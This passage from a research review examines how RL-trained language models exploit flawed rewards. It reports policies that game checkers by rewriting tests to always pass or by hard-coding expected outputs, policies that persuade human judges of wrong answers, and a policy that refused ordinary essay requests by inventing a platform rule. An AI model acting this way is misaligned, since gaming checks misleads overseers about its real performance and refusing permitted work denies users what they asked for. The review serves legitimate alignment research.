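Nobody has repeated the human study with the corrected policies, and a policy that answers more questions correctly could still become more persuasive when wrong. The new runs covered only the general reward model. In programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code had shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might encourage dense code. They did no corrected training on those tasks, but would be somewhat surprised if these limits caused most of the effect.

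In a reply published with the critique, Wen's group explain that they deliberately gave the reward models flaws to represent people who lack the time to check a long text. They also say that shortened inputs are common in reinforcement learning software. On the forum LessWrong, where the critique appeared as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a commenter objected that the original paper had presented its setup as natural and that other researchers had cited it that way.

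The reply is a reasonable defence of giving the reward model no access to the story, since a judge with three minutes is in a similar position. It is a weaker defence of withholding most of the story from the policy, because the policy could then improve almost only by becoming more persuasive. The programming result is better evidence about policies that could have learned to give correct answers, although its reward imitated human checking.

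### Judges with more time or help

Both policies were small, and even the starting policies often misled the judges. More recent experiments test whether people do better with more time or with AI help.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, lines of code that check a function's result. Each programmer judged ten assertions, shown with the short functions they checked, in 45 to 60 minutes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and neither model had been trained to make them persuasive. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident in both cases.

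Plain-English explanations gave no overall benefit. Judges were less accurate with inaccurate or incomplete explanations than with accurate ones, but their average confidence was higher than with no explanation (4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99). A policy that learns to add confident explanations to wrong code could therefore gain approval even from experienced programmers.

In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people questioned a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about seven minutes on each question. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time after questioning the model. The model by itself was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better if they had accepted all of its answers.

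Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers reached 73% accuracy, which was not significantly different from the model's own. Reading the arguments helped most when the model's answer was wrong. Across the experiment, participants overruled a wrong answer in 72 conversations, and in 40 of these they did so by drawing out contradictions, combining what they learned from different questions, or both. In a second study, searching online made people more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

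Assistance often raises judges' average accuracy without correcting the errors that a policy could exploit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing an AI system's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the system got right. The 5.3-point gain on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that accuracy among 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with AI help. When the advice came with a citation they considered supportive, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, against 34% without one. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, against 92% without such a citation. The physicians decided which citations were supportive, so part of this difference may arise because they already found the advice plausible.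 Even so, the pattern helps explain why invented evidence was effective on the reading task.

Some results are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people reviewing legal filings caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes, and that the gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from its errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking AI-generated answers worked faster with retrieved passages than with the full source document, and were about as accurate. AI-written explanations also saved time, but led people to accept too many wrong answers.

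Feedback can also help. Participants in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) adjusted how much they relied on a model to how reliable it was when they learned the right answers afterwards. Without that feedback, the experiments found no significant adjustment.

### Errors that a policy can learn

Human mistakes would do little lasting damage to training if they were random. Suppose judges give the wrong verdict on a fraction e of outputs, whatever the outputs look like. Then

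approval = e + (1 − 2e) · correctness

As long as e is below one half, the policy with the highest approval is also the most often correct. The noise makes training slower, but more labels can average it out. Synthetic labels with random flips, such as those that Aouad and colleagues used, represent this kind of error.

Wen's programming judges made a different kind of error. Their ratings correlated only 0.49 with true correctness. If correctness were all that two judges' ratings had in common, they would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The actual figure was 0.63, so the judges agreed largely for other reasons. Some of these may be legitimate, since a program that fails one test out of 34 counts as wrong but is nearly right. The imitation reward's correlation of 0.59 suggests that the judges also relied on simple tests.

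A reward model can learn the habits that judges share because those habits are regular, and a policy can then exploit them. Suppose judges approve 65% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. A policy that is right half the time would have an approval rate of 56%. To reach 65% through accuracy alone, it would have to answer every question correctly. It could also reach 65% without getting more answers right, by making its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones.

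Collecting more labels from the same judges would reproduce these errors more precisely. Fresh comparisons prevented the endless volleys in Pong because the synthetic judge recognized the better clip every time. They are less reliable here because a person convinced by the new policy's false argument will label it as the better answer, and the updated reward model will learn to reward it.

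## Faulty checkers and gains that need no correct reward

Checkers, like human judges, make systematic mistakes. A unit test that misses a bug, for example, misses it every time. The gap between two policies is meaningful only if the checker is right and each policy's improvement comes from the content of its reward. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that either assumption can fail.

### A checker that accepts a list instead of a rule

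Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, tested language models on logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the puzzle's trains and compares the results with the labels, so it also accepts an answer that just names every eastbound train.

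To measure the true result, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, kept their properties, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check and failed the second. The table shows results on the 250 hardest puzzles, and its last column adds the first two to give the score under the usual checker.

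| Model | Solved with a rule | Shortcuts | Accepted by the usual checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0% | 2% |

The usual checker would rank GPT-5 Nano first, although that model found a rule for only 3% of the puzzles. More reasoning led GPT-5 Mini to take more shortcuts. Across all 1,000 puzzles, it took none at low effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort.

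Helff and colleagues attribute shortcuts to training on verifiable rewards, because models without that training took none. This comparison is weak evidence, since they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models trained on verifiable rewards also took no shortcuts.

Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the renaming check. Under the usual checker, the training reward and the true result rose together until about step 250. The true result then levelled off while the training reward kept climbing, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

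### A policy that can edit its own test

In the puzzles, the policy could only submit an answer, but in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) it could also change the checker. The task is to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The policy receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can rewrite both. The test result is the training reward. The researchers separately checked the expression against the original numbers and target, and did not use this check in training. An answer that passes the test without solving the problem counts as gaming.

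Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to game the test. The researchers then added a common preparatory step, training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They used about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After this preparation and the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gamed 96% of the problems, almost always by making the test return "True" for any answer. Its actual performance fell as its training reward rose. Llama-3.1-8B, prepared the same way, hardly gamed the test at all.

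When the researchers removed the cheating solutions first, gaming by the Qwen model stayed near zero and its true result reached about 78%. A developer can also block this kind of gaming by making the test file read-only, but that would not have helped with the train puzzles.

The gaming carried over to HumanEval, where the policy had access to up to three tests per problem. Among programs that passed those tests, the share that gamed them rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Most of the gaming consisted of hard-coding the expected outputs. These rates are less certain than those on the number problems because a language model identified the gaming, and its labels had moderate to substantial agreement with human labels.

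### Programs that pass only the tests they can see

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers much longer programs, with 30 tasks ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The researchers tested existing coding agents without training them, but the agents repeatedly revised their code to pass a visible set of tests. Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. The researchers measured gaming as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

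All the models had nearly perfect scores on the visible tests. The gap between the two pass rates tended to be larger for longer programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

In the most extreme case, an agent was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. That program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

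Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count this as gaming too, but an unfinished program written without any gaming would fail the same tests. Adding tests that combine features to the visible set cut the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 points to 9 for the database task, but widened it by 25 points for the compiler. The gap therefore shows how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not how much of the overstatement comes from gaming.

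### When wrong acceptances do little harm

A checker can accept many wrong answers without much effect on what the policy learns. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short programming problems. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used a stricter set of about 105. Everything else was the same, including the five random seeds and the 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main analysis.

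The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stricter tests. On new problems scored with the stricter tests, however, the policies trained on the original tests did only 0.20 points worse, and a difference above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. An audit found that 48% of the programs counted as wrongly rewarded were incorrect. Most of the others had failed the stricter tests because of problems such as faulty tests or invalid inputs.

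The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests did not grow during training. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same mistakes, and the original tests did not catch them. Zhang tested only small models over a short run, so a larger policy might still learn to exploit these tests.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies and conclude that the harm from a faulty checker depends mainly on whether a policy can find an error and reproduce it. In one experiment they describe, Egashira and colleagues planted errors in an arithmetic checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When it instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that the checker accepted only half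 the time.

This helps explain why Zhang's result differs from Helff's. A list of names passes the usual checker on every train puzzle, so a policy rewarded for one learns a trick that works on the next puzzle too. But a wrong program that passes three tests usually does so for only one problem.

### Measuring a checker's errors during training

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, show how such a measurement can mislead when success has several requirements. In their GSM8K experiment, an answer had to be correct and in the right format to succeed, but a learned checker scored only the format. They measured how often this checker scored a random successful answer above a random failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. As the policy improved,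 the figure fell from 0.92 to 0.51, so the checker appeared to have stopped working.

The measurement is an average over two kinds of failure:

measured accuracy = (1 − q) · (accuracy on format failures) + q · (accuracy on other failures)

Here q is the share of failed answers that have the right format. Before training, q was 0.16, which gives 0.84 × 0.997 + 0.16 × 0.507, or 0.92. After training, q was 0.96, which gives 0.04 × 0.995 + 0.96 × 0.489, or 0.51. The checker still recognized bad formatting almost perfectly, but the trained policy made few formatting mistakes. Most of the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format, which a format checker cannot detect.

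Cieślak and Łubiński therefore recommend testing each checker on cases that fail the condition it is meant to judge. They also warn against retraining it only on the policy's latest outputs, which may contain too few of those cases to learn from. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for incorrect answers that the checker accepts before training begins. This search could still miss errors that appear only during training, like the gibberish that Huang's checker wrongly accepted.

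### Random rewards that raise accuracy

A policy trained with a perfect checker may still improve for reasons other than the checker's verdicts. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. By the usual calculation, random rewards recovered 74% of the gain. Rewarding wrong answers added about 24 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with such rewards.

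*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Without clipping, random rewards should cancel out, since each output is as likely to gain probability as to lose it. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.85 and the limit is 20% either way, so the bounds are 0.68 and 1.02. When the probability falls below 0.68, clipping leaves a net push back up. There is no matching push down, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so never reaches the upper bound. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely. A token at 0.5 has bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 and can cross both, so it gets no one-sided push.

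Random rewards would then strengthen behaviors the policy already has, which helps if those behaviors lead to right answers. Qwen, for example, often reasons by writing code, even when it cannot run it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a commentary on the study, reports that the share of responses that do this rose from about 65% to more than 90%, and that accuracy rose with it.

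### Memory, mathematical ability or formatting

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses about why Qwen benefits and Llama does not. One is that Qwen's original training data included the test problems, so any reward could prompt it to recall the answers. The other is that Qwen is better at mathematics, so even noisy training helps.

Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and its continuation contained the right answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem exactly, and Qwen answered only 2% correctly from the partial text. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the MATH-500 problems.

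Wu and colleagues tested whether memorization also explains the gains by generating new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps and training Qwen on problems of 5 and 10 steps. Only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly destroyed the model's accuracy. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination, not mathematical ability.

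The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring long decimal calculations, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. Random rewards may fail on them because Qwen has no reliable habit to strengthen. Results on another problem set, MinervaMath, also complicate the contamination account. Qwen completed fewer than 1% of the MinervaMath problems from partial text, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) lists MinervaMath and MATH-500 as the two sets with the largest changes under spurious rewards.

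Some of the gain may come from starting scores that were too low. Wu and colleagues found that putting MATH-500 problems in the official chat format lowered the base Qwen models' scores by about 20 points or more. Training can recover those points by teaching the model to handle the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several studies of reinforcement learning, and argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt.

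Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, show how much a model can gain from formatting. One of their rewards checked only whether a program could read the answer as valid mathematics. Another also favoured responses of moderate length. Neither reward used the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy on three tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Format only | Format and length | Answer key |
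|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 56.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% | 38.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 27.7% | 31.8% | 32.9% |

The format reward alone recovered 91% of the gain from the answer key for Qwen and 44% for Mathstral, so formatting matters less for some models. About 85% of Qwen's improvement came in the first 15 steps. In a separate measurement on MATH-500, the format reward raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%, which suggests that many of the original failures were due to formatting.

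Memorized answers cannot explain all of these gains. On three sets of problems that Wu and colleagues had found uncontaminated, Qwen's average rose from 5.2% to 14.6% with the format reward and 16.3% with the answer key. With clipping turned off, the reward for format and length still brought Qwen to 55.0% on the original tests, so clipping was not necessary for that result. However, a format reward carries some information, so clipping could still explain why random rewards work.

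### Counting from the random-reward run

Without a control, a learned reward gets credit for improvement that coin flips would also have produced. Suppose a policy starts at 60%. It reaches 68% with random rewards, 74% with a learned reward and 76% with the answer key. The usual share of gain recovered is 14 points out of 16, or 88%. But 8 of those points required no information about the answers. The corrected share counts from the random-reward run:

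corrected share = (learned reward − random reward) / (answer key − random reward)

This gives 6 points out of 8, or 75%. The difference matters more for a poor reward. A learned reward that did no better than coin flips would also reach 68%, so its usual share would be 50% and its corrected share would be zero. The correction hardly changes the main result of Agnihotri and Kapoor, because their coin-flip run gained little.

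The corrected share is also more sensitive to chance because its denominator is smaller. If the random-reward run had reached 67% and the answer-key run 77%, the corrected share would be 70%. If they had reached 69% and 75%, it would be 83%. Each of the three rewards therefore needs several runs.

A format-only control can be stricter than a random one. In Xin's experiment, only 1.4 points separated the format reward from the answer key for Qwen, and a single problem on the smallest test changes the average by 1.1 points. If a learned reward had matched the answer key there, that would have been little evidence that it could recognize right answers. Gupta and Joshi recommend using both controls, more than one model family, and test problems newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

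### Which way each fault biases the gap

If a policy learns to exploit its checker and the same checker scores the final comparison, the measured gap will be too large in that policy's favour. Suppose the ground-truth-trained policy scores 85% but solves only 60% of the problems, while the preference-trained policy scores 70% and solves 70%. The ground-truth-trained policy then appears 15 points better when it is actually 10 points worse.

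Scoring both policies with a stricter checker corrects those scores but can leave a bias in the other direction. The ground-truth-trained policy may have learned less from the faulty checker than it would have from a sound one, so the gap between the policies may understate how much training on preferences hurts performance. In Zhang's experiment, the shortfall in learning was about 0.2 points, whereas in Countdown-Code, gaming the checker displaced much of the real problem-solving. The gap can also be too small when the faulty checker labeled the learned reward's training data, because both policies may then exploit the same errors.

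Errors that affect both policies' outputs equally shrink the gap in a predictable way. If the checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, then

measured gap = (1 − a − b) · true gap

If a is 5% and b is 14%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.1 points. The share of gain recovered stays the same, because every difference in accuracy shrinks by the same factor. But if the checker rejects right answers in unfamiliar formats, and only the policy trained with it learns the accepted format, the measured gap is too large.

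If both policies gain equally from effects that need no correct reward, the gap between them in points stays the same, but the usual measure, the share of gain recovered, rises. An unsuitable prompt format that lowers the starting score also raises this share. Contaminated test problems can also reduce the gap itself. When both policies can recall the same answers, a learned reward looks closer to the answer key than it would on new problems.

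## What the gaps say about tasks that have no checker

Most requests to a language model, such as those for a summary, medical advice or an experiment plan, have no answer key. In August 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used games to make an argument about such tasks. He called a reward model "just a vibe check" that measures what looks good to people, not whether an answer solves the problem (quoted in Willison, 2024). The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's secret ingredient may be holding back LLM capabilities* describes his thought experiment, in which AlphaGo trains on about 100,000 human comparisons of Go positions instead of on won games. Tesauro had run a similar comparison in backgammon, and the network trained on an expert's choices lost.

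The argument has three premises:

- The same mechanism produces the gap on both kinds of task: a learned reward contains errors, and training exploits them.
- Human labels are no more accurate on tasks that nobody can check.
- Without a checker, nobody can see true reward peak and stop training there.

If all three hold, preference-trained policies fall short by at least as much on uncheckable tasks as on checkable ones, but nobody can measure the shortfall on the uncheckable ones.

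### Training against a rubric

The most direct evidence on the mechanism comes from rubrics. A rubric lists weighted criteria, such as "mentions the risk of bleeding", for answers to one question. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using one judge model to score its answers against rubrics and supply the reward. Three stronger models from different companies then scored the same answers against the same rubrics. The reward used no human comparisons, and no policy was trained on a true reward, so the study cannot measure the gap between preference-trained and ground-truth-trained policies. It can show whether the training reward differs from the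 stronger models' scores.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected. They also had judges rate the answers without a rubric.

| Subject and training judge | Agreement with panel before training | New credits rejected by whole panel | Change in overall quality (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
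| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 15–21%, no rise | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 19–28%, no rise | −0.31 |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test that uses criteria written by physicians, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising at the end.

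The training judge made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers. It accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims missing from the answer, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, in nearly the same proportions. Each setup was trained only once, but the pattern in medicine also held for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

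### What the rubric leaves out

The last column of the table shows a second problem: answers got worse even with the stronger judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubrics. Completeness improved by 1.07 points on the 7-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

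Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubric weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to getting facts right or leaving something out. A rubric's writer can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not change the rubric weights and retrain the policy. The visible tests in SpecBench were incomplete in a similar way.

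Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a range of judges, then scored the policies with three expensive models. Training with a cheap judge, Gemma 4 26B, produced on average 95% of the improvement from the best judge in the pool. An even cheaper judge produced 82% on average, but only 46% on one medical test set.

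Agreement with the expensive models helped identify very weak judges but did not reliably rank the others. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with those models about equally well. The 8-billion-parameter policy trained with Gemma as its judge was among the best, but the one judged by Qwen3 8B, a copy of the model it started from, ended below its starting score.

These results cover mistakes by the judge but not flaws in the rubric. The expensive models scored the policies on the same kind of rubric that the training judges used, so an answer that satisfied its rubric but was worse overall would still have counted as an improvement.

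### How often experts agree

Uncheckable tasks have no answer key to mark human labels against, so researchers measure how often experts agree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had 10 AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Working alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that the researchers had discussed with a colleague and were strongly confident in. In the final set of 92 pairs, which also required a clear difference in scores, agreement was an estimated 77%.

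If two judges are each right with probability q and make independent mistakes, then

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to judges who are right 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% to judges who are right 87% of the time. Shared mistakes also produce agreement, so the true accuracy could be lower. For comparison, the judges in Wen and colleagues' experiments were right 57% to 69% of the time before any policy was trained to win their approval.

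Other studies of research ideas also find low agreement. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports 61%. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), agreement among annotators choosing the better proposal was 0.238, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing the experts with AI judges does not solve the problem. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, and in *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), AI judges agreed with a human panel's rankings less than individual reviewers did.

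More labels can average out random disagreement, so low agreement alone does not show a large gap. In the study of scientists, reward models fitted to scientists' preferences predicted new ones 62% to 69% of the time, above the 61% agreement between people. Averaging does not remove errors that experts share, and agreement rates cannot reveal them.

Drawing on the discussions in the TASTE study, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal and 9% to one not knowing earlier work. More time might have prevented much of this noise. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

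Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise. That claim is weaker for tasks that are easy to judge. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives the example of choosing the better of two backflips, which people can do reliably even though few could write down an exact reward for a backflip.

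### Whether anyone can see the peak

In Mahmoud's experiments, the training reward was highest at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, so it gave no warning that the panel's score had already peaked. The researchers found a signal that did, without using an outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled 10 answers to each question, and calculated how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric:

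signal = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it

The signal is normally negative. It approaches zero as the policy learns to write what it would write if it could see the rubric. With the weaker judge, the signal peaked partway through training and then levelled off or fell. In all four main runs, its peak came within 100 steps of the panel score's peak.

This signal is only as trustworthy as the panel that validated it, and a strong judge can be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 responses to general requests on a scale of 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges on those scores. They then used those judges to train policies and had the gold judge score the results.

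When judges scored answers immediately, the gold score rose and then fell, as Gao's team had found. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did not prevent the fall. Judges that reasoned before scoring appeared to prevent it, as the gold score kept climbing and rose fastest after 700 to 1,000 steps.

The researchers inspected 100 outputs from one policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found the same strategy in all of them. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The trick still worked on the gold judge after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to describe it. The policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test judged by GPT-4.1, while OpenAI's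 o3 scored 92.4%.

A developer who plotted only the gold scores would have seen no peak, but anyone who read a few answers would have noticed the failure. The premise that nobody can see the peak is therefore too strong for crude exploitation, though it is more plausible for subtle exploitation, such as the persuasive wrong arguments that misled Wen's judges.

### Reasons to expect a smaller gap

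In tasks that are matters of taste, such as writing poetry, a reader's preference may be the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. Label error then largely disappears, but the reward model still has to generalize from a limited sample, and the policy can still exploit the reward model's mistakes. For example, a policy could earn a high reward by citing an invented rule against essays, even though the person who asked for an essay would not prefer that response.

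Many tasks without a checker are only partly matters of taste. In the TASTE discussions, 21% of disagreements came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts that nobody has yet established, such as how well a technique would generalize. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* warns more generally that preference learning treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are not.

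Another objection is that small errors lower scores more on checkable tasks than on essays. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. A policy gets 97% of steps right before training, 98% after training on preferences, or 99% after training on the checked result instead. It then solves 54%, 67% or 82% of problems, so the two trained versions differ by 15 points. If an essay's quality is the share of its 20 sentences that are sound, they differ by 1 point.

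This is a good reason not to assume that a gap in points measured on mathematics will be the same on essays. The share of gain recovered changes much less in the example, from 45% for the solutions to 50% for the essays. In some open-ended tasks, as in mathematics, one error can ruin an answer, such as a false statement in otherwise sound medical advice. Partial credit also encourages padding, as it did in mathematics.

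The most empirical objection is that a large gap is not inevitable, because learned rewards sometimes match the answer key, as in ScalePRM and *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. But both used judges larger than the policy, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* adjusted its judge using solutions known to be right or wrong, which are not available for a task without a checker.

### Practising with a hidden key

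Developers can test their methods for uncheckable tasks on a checkable task, provided they hide the key during training:

1. Choose a checkable task that resembles the real one in length, difficulty and what the judges can see.
2. Collect comparisons, fit the reward model and train the policy as if no key existed, saving the policy at regular intervals.
3. Score every saved policy with the key and find the peak.
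4. Look for a rule that would have stopped training near the peak using only quantities available without the key, such as KL divergence, disagreement among judges or Mahmoud's signal.
5. Try the rule on other checkable tasks, then use it on the real one.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) carried out much of the first half in *Soft-SVeRL*. Their task was following instructions that rules can check, such as a word limit or a banned word. For the learned reward, one language model turned each prompt into a checklist and another judged whether the response met each item, without using the rules or any human comparisons. Training on this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the IFEval test, as graded by the rules, from 73.9% to 85.0%. Training directly on the rules raised it to 88.9%, so the learned reward fell 3.9 points short and recovered 74% of the gain.

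They also used the key to find the source of the gap. After 200 steps, the policy trained on generated checklists scored 84.0%. Giving the same judge the true list of requirements raised this to 86.6%, and replacing the judge with rules raised it to 87.2%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the checklists rather than the judge, which fits Mahmoud's finding that a good judge cannot make up for a poor rubric.

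In another run, the policy judged its own responses. Its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The researchers attribute the drop to the policy learning to answer "yes" to almost every checklist item. Without an answer key, the rising reward would have looked like progress. The researchers did not look for a stopping rule. They also reported the best result from several learning rates, and if they used IFEval scores to choose it, the key was not fully hidden.

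A stopping rule should allow for differences in the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues recommend raising the limit on KL divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer who practised with 10,000 comparisons and has 100,000 for the real task would raise the limit by log 10, or about 2.3. The rule should also favour stopping early, because accuracy can collapse within 50 steps, as it did in one of Tao and colleagues' mathematics runs.

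### What would make the transfer fail

The practice task may not resemble the real one closely enough. Bowkis and colleagues raise this problem for policies trained on easier tasks when nobody can directly evaluate their performance on the hard task. The problem applies equally to a stopping rule.

Transfer can fail even between two checkable tasks. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* (2026), training an image-reading model on a judge's preferences raised its accuracy on new MathVista problems from 65% to 73%. On another test, MMMU, the same recipe raised accuracy by 3.8 points on the training problems but lowered it by 0.8 points on new ones. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a judge with no training on web-browsing tasks still scored a successful attempt above a failed one 90% of the time. The rate was only 79% for a judge with no training on one set of customer-service-style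 tool-use dialogues, and the method could certify very few of that judge's verdicts.

The policy may also find a different exploit at a different time. The invented rules in Liu's experiment took hold only after hundreds of steps, so a shorter practice run would have missed them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly addresses this with a testbed that has known biases planted in the judge. Researchers can then see when a policy starts to exploit a bias, even on an open-ended task, but they still have to guess which biases real judges have.

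If the policy memorizes answers to the practice problems, its score could also keep rising after the reward has stopped helping, and the rule would then permit too much training on the real task.

Finally, quality on the real task may not have a single peak. A mathematical answer is right or wrong, but Mahmoud's medical answers became more complete while they became less accurate. Where to stop depends on how much accuracy is worth giving up for completeness, which cannot be determined from another task's answer key.
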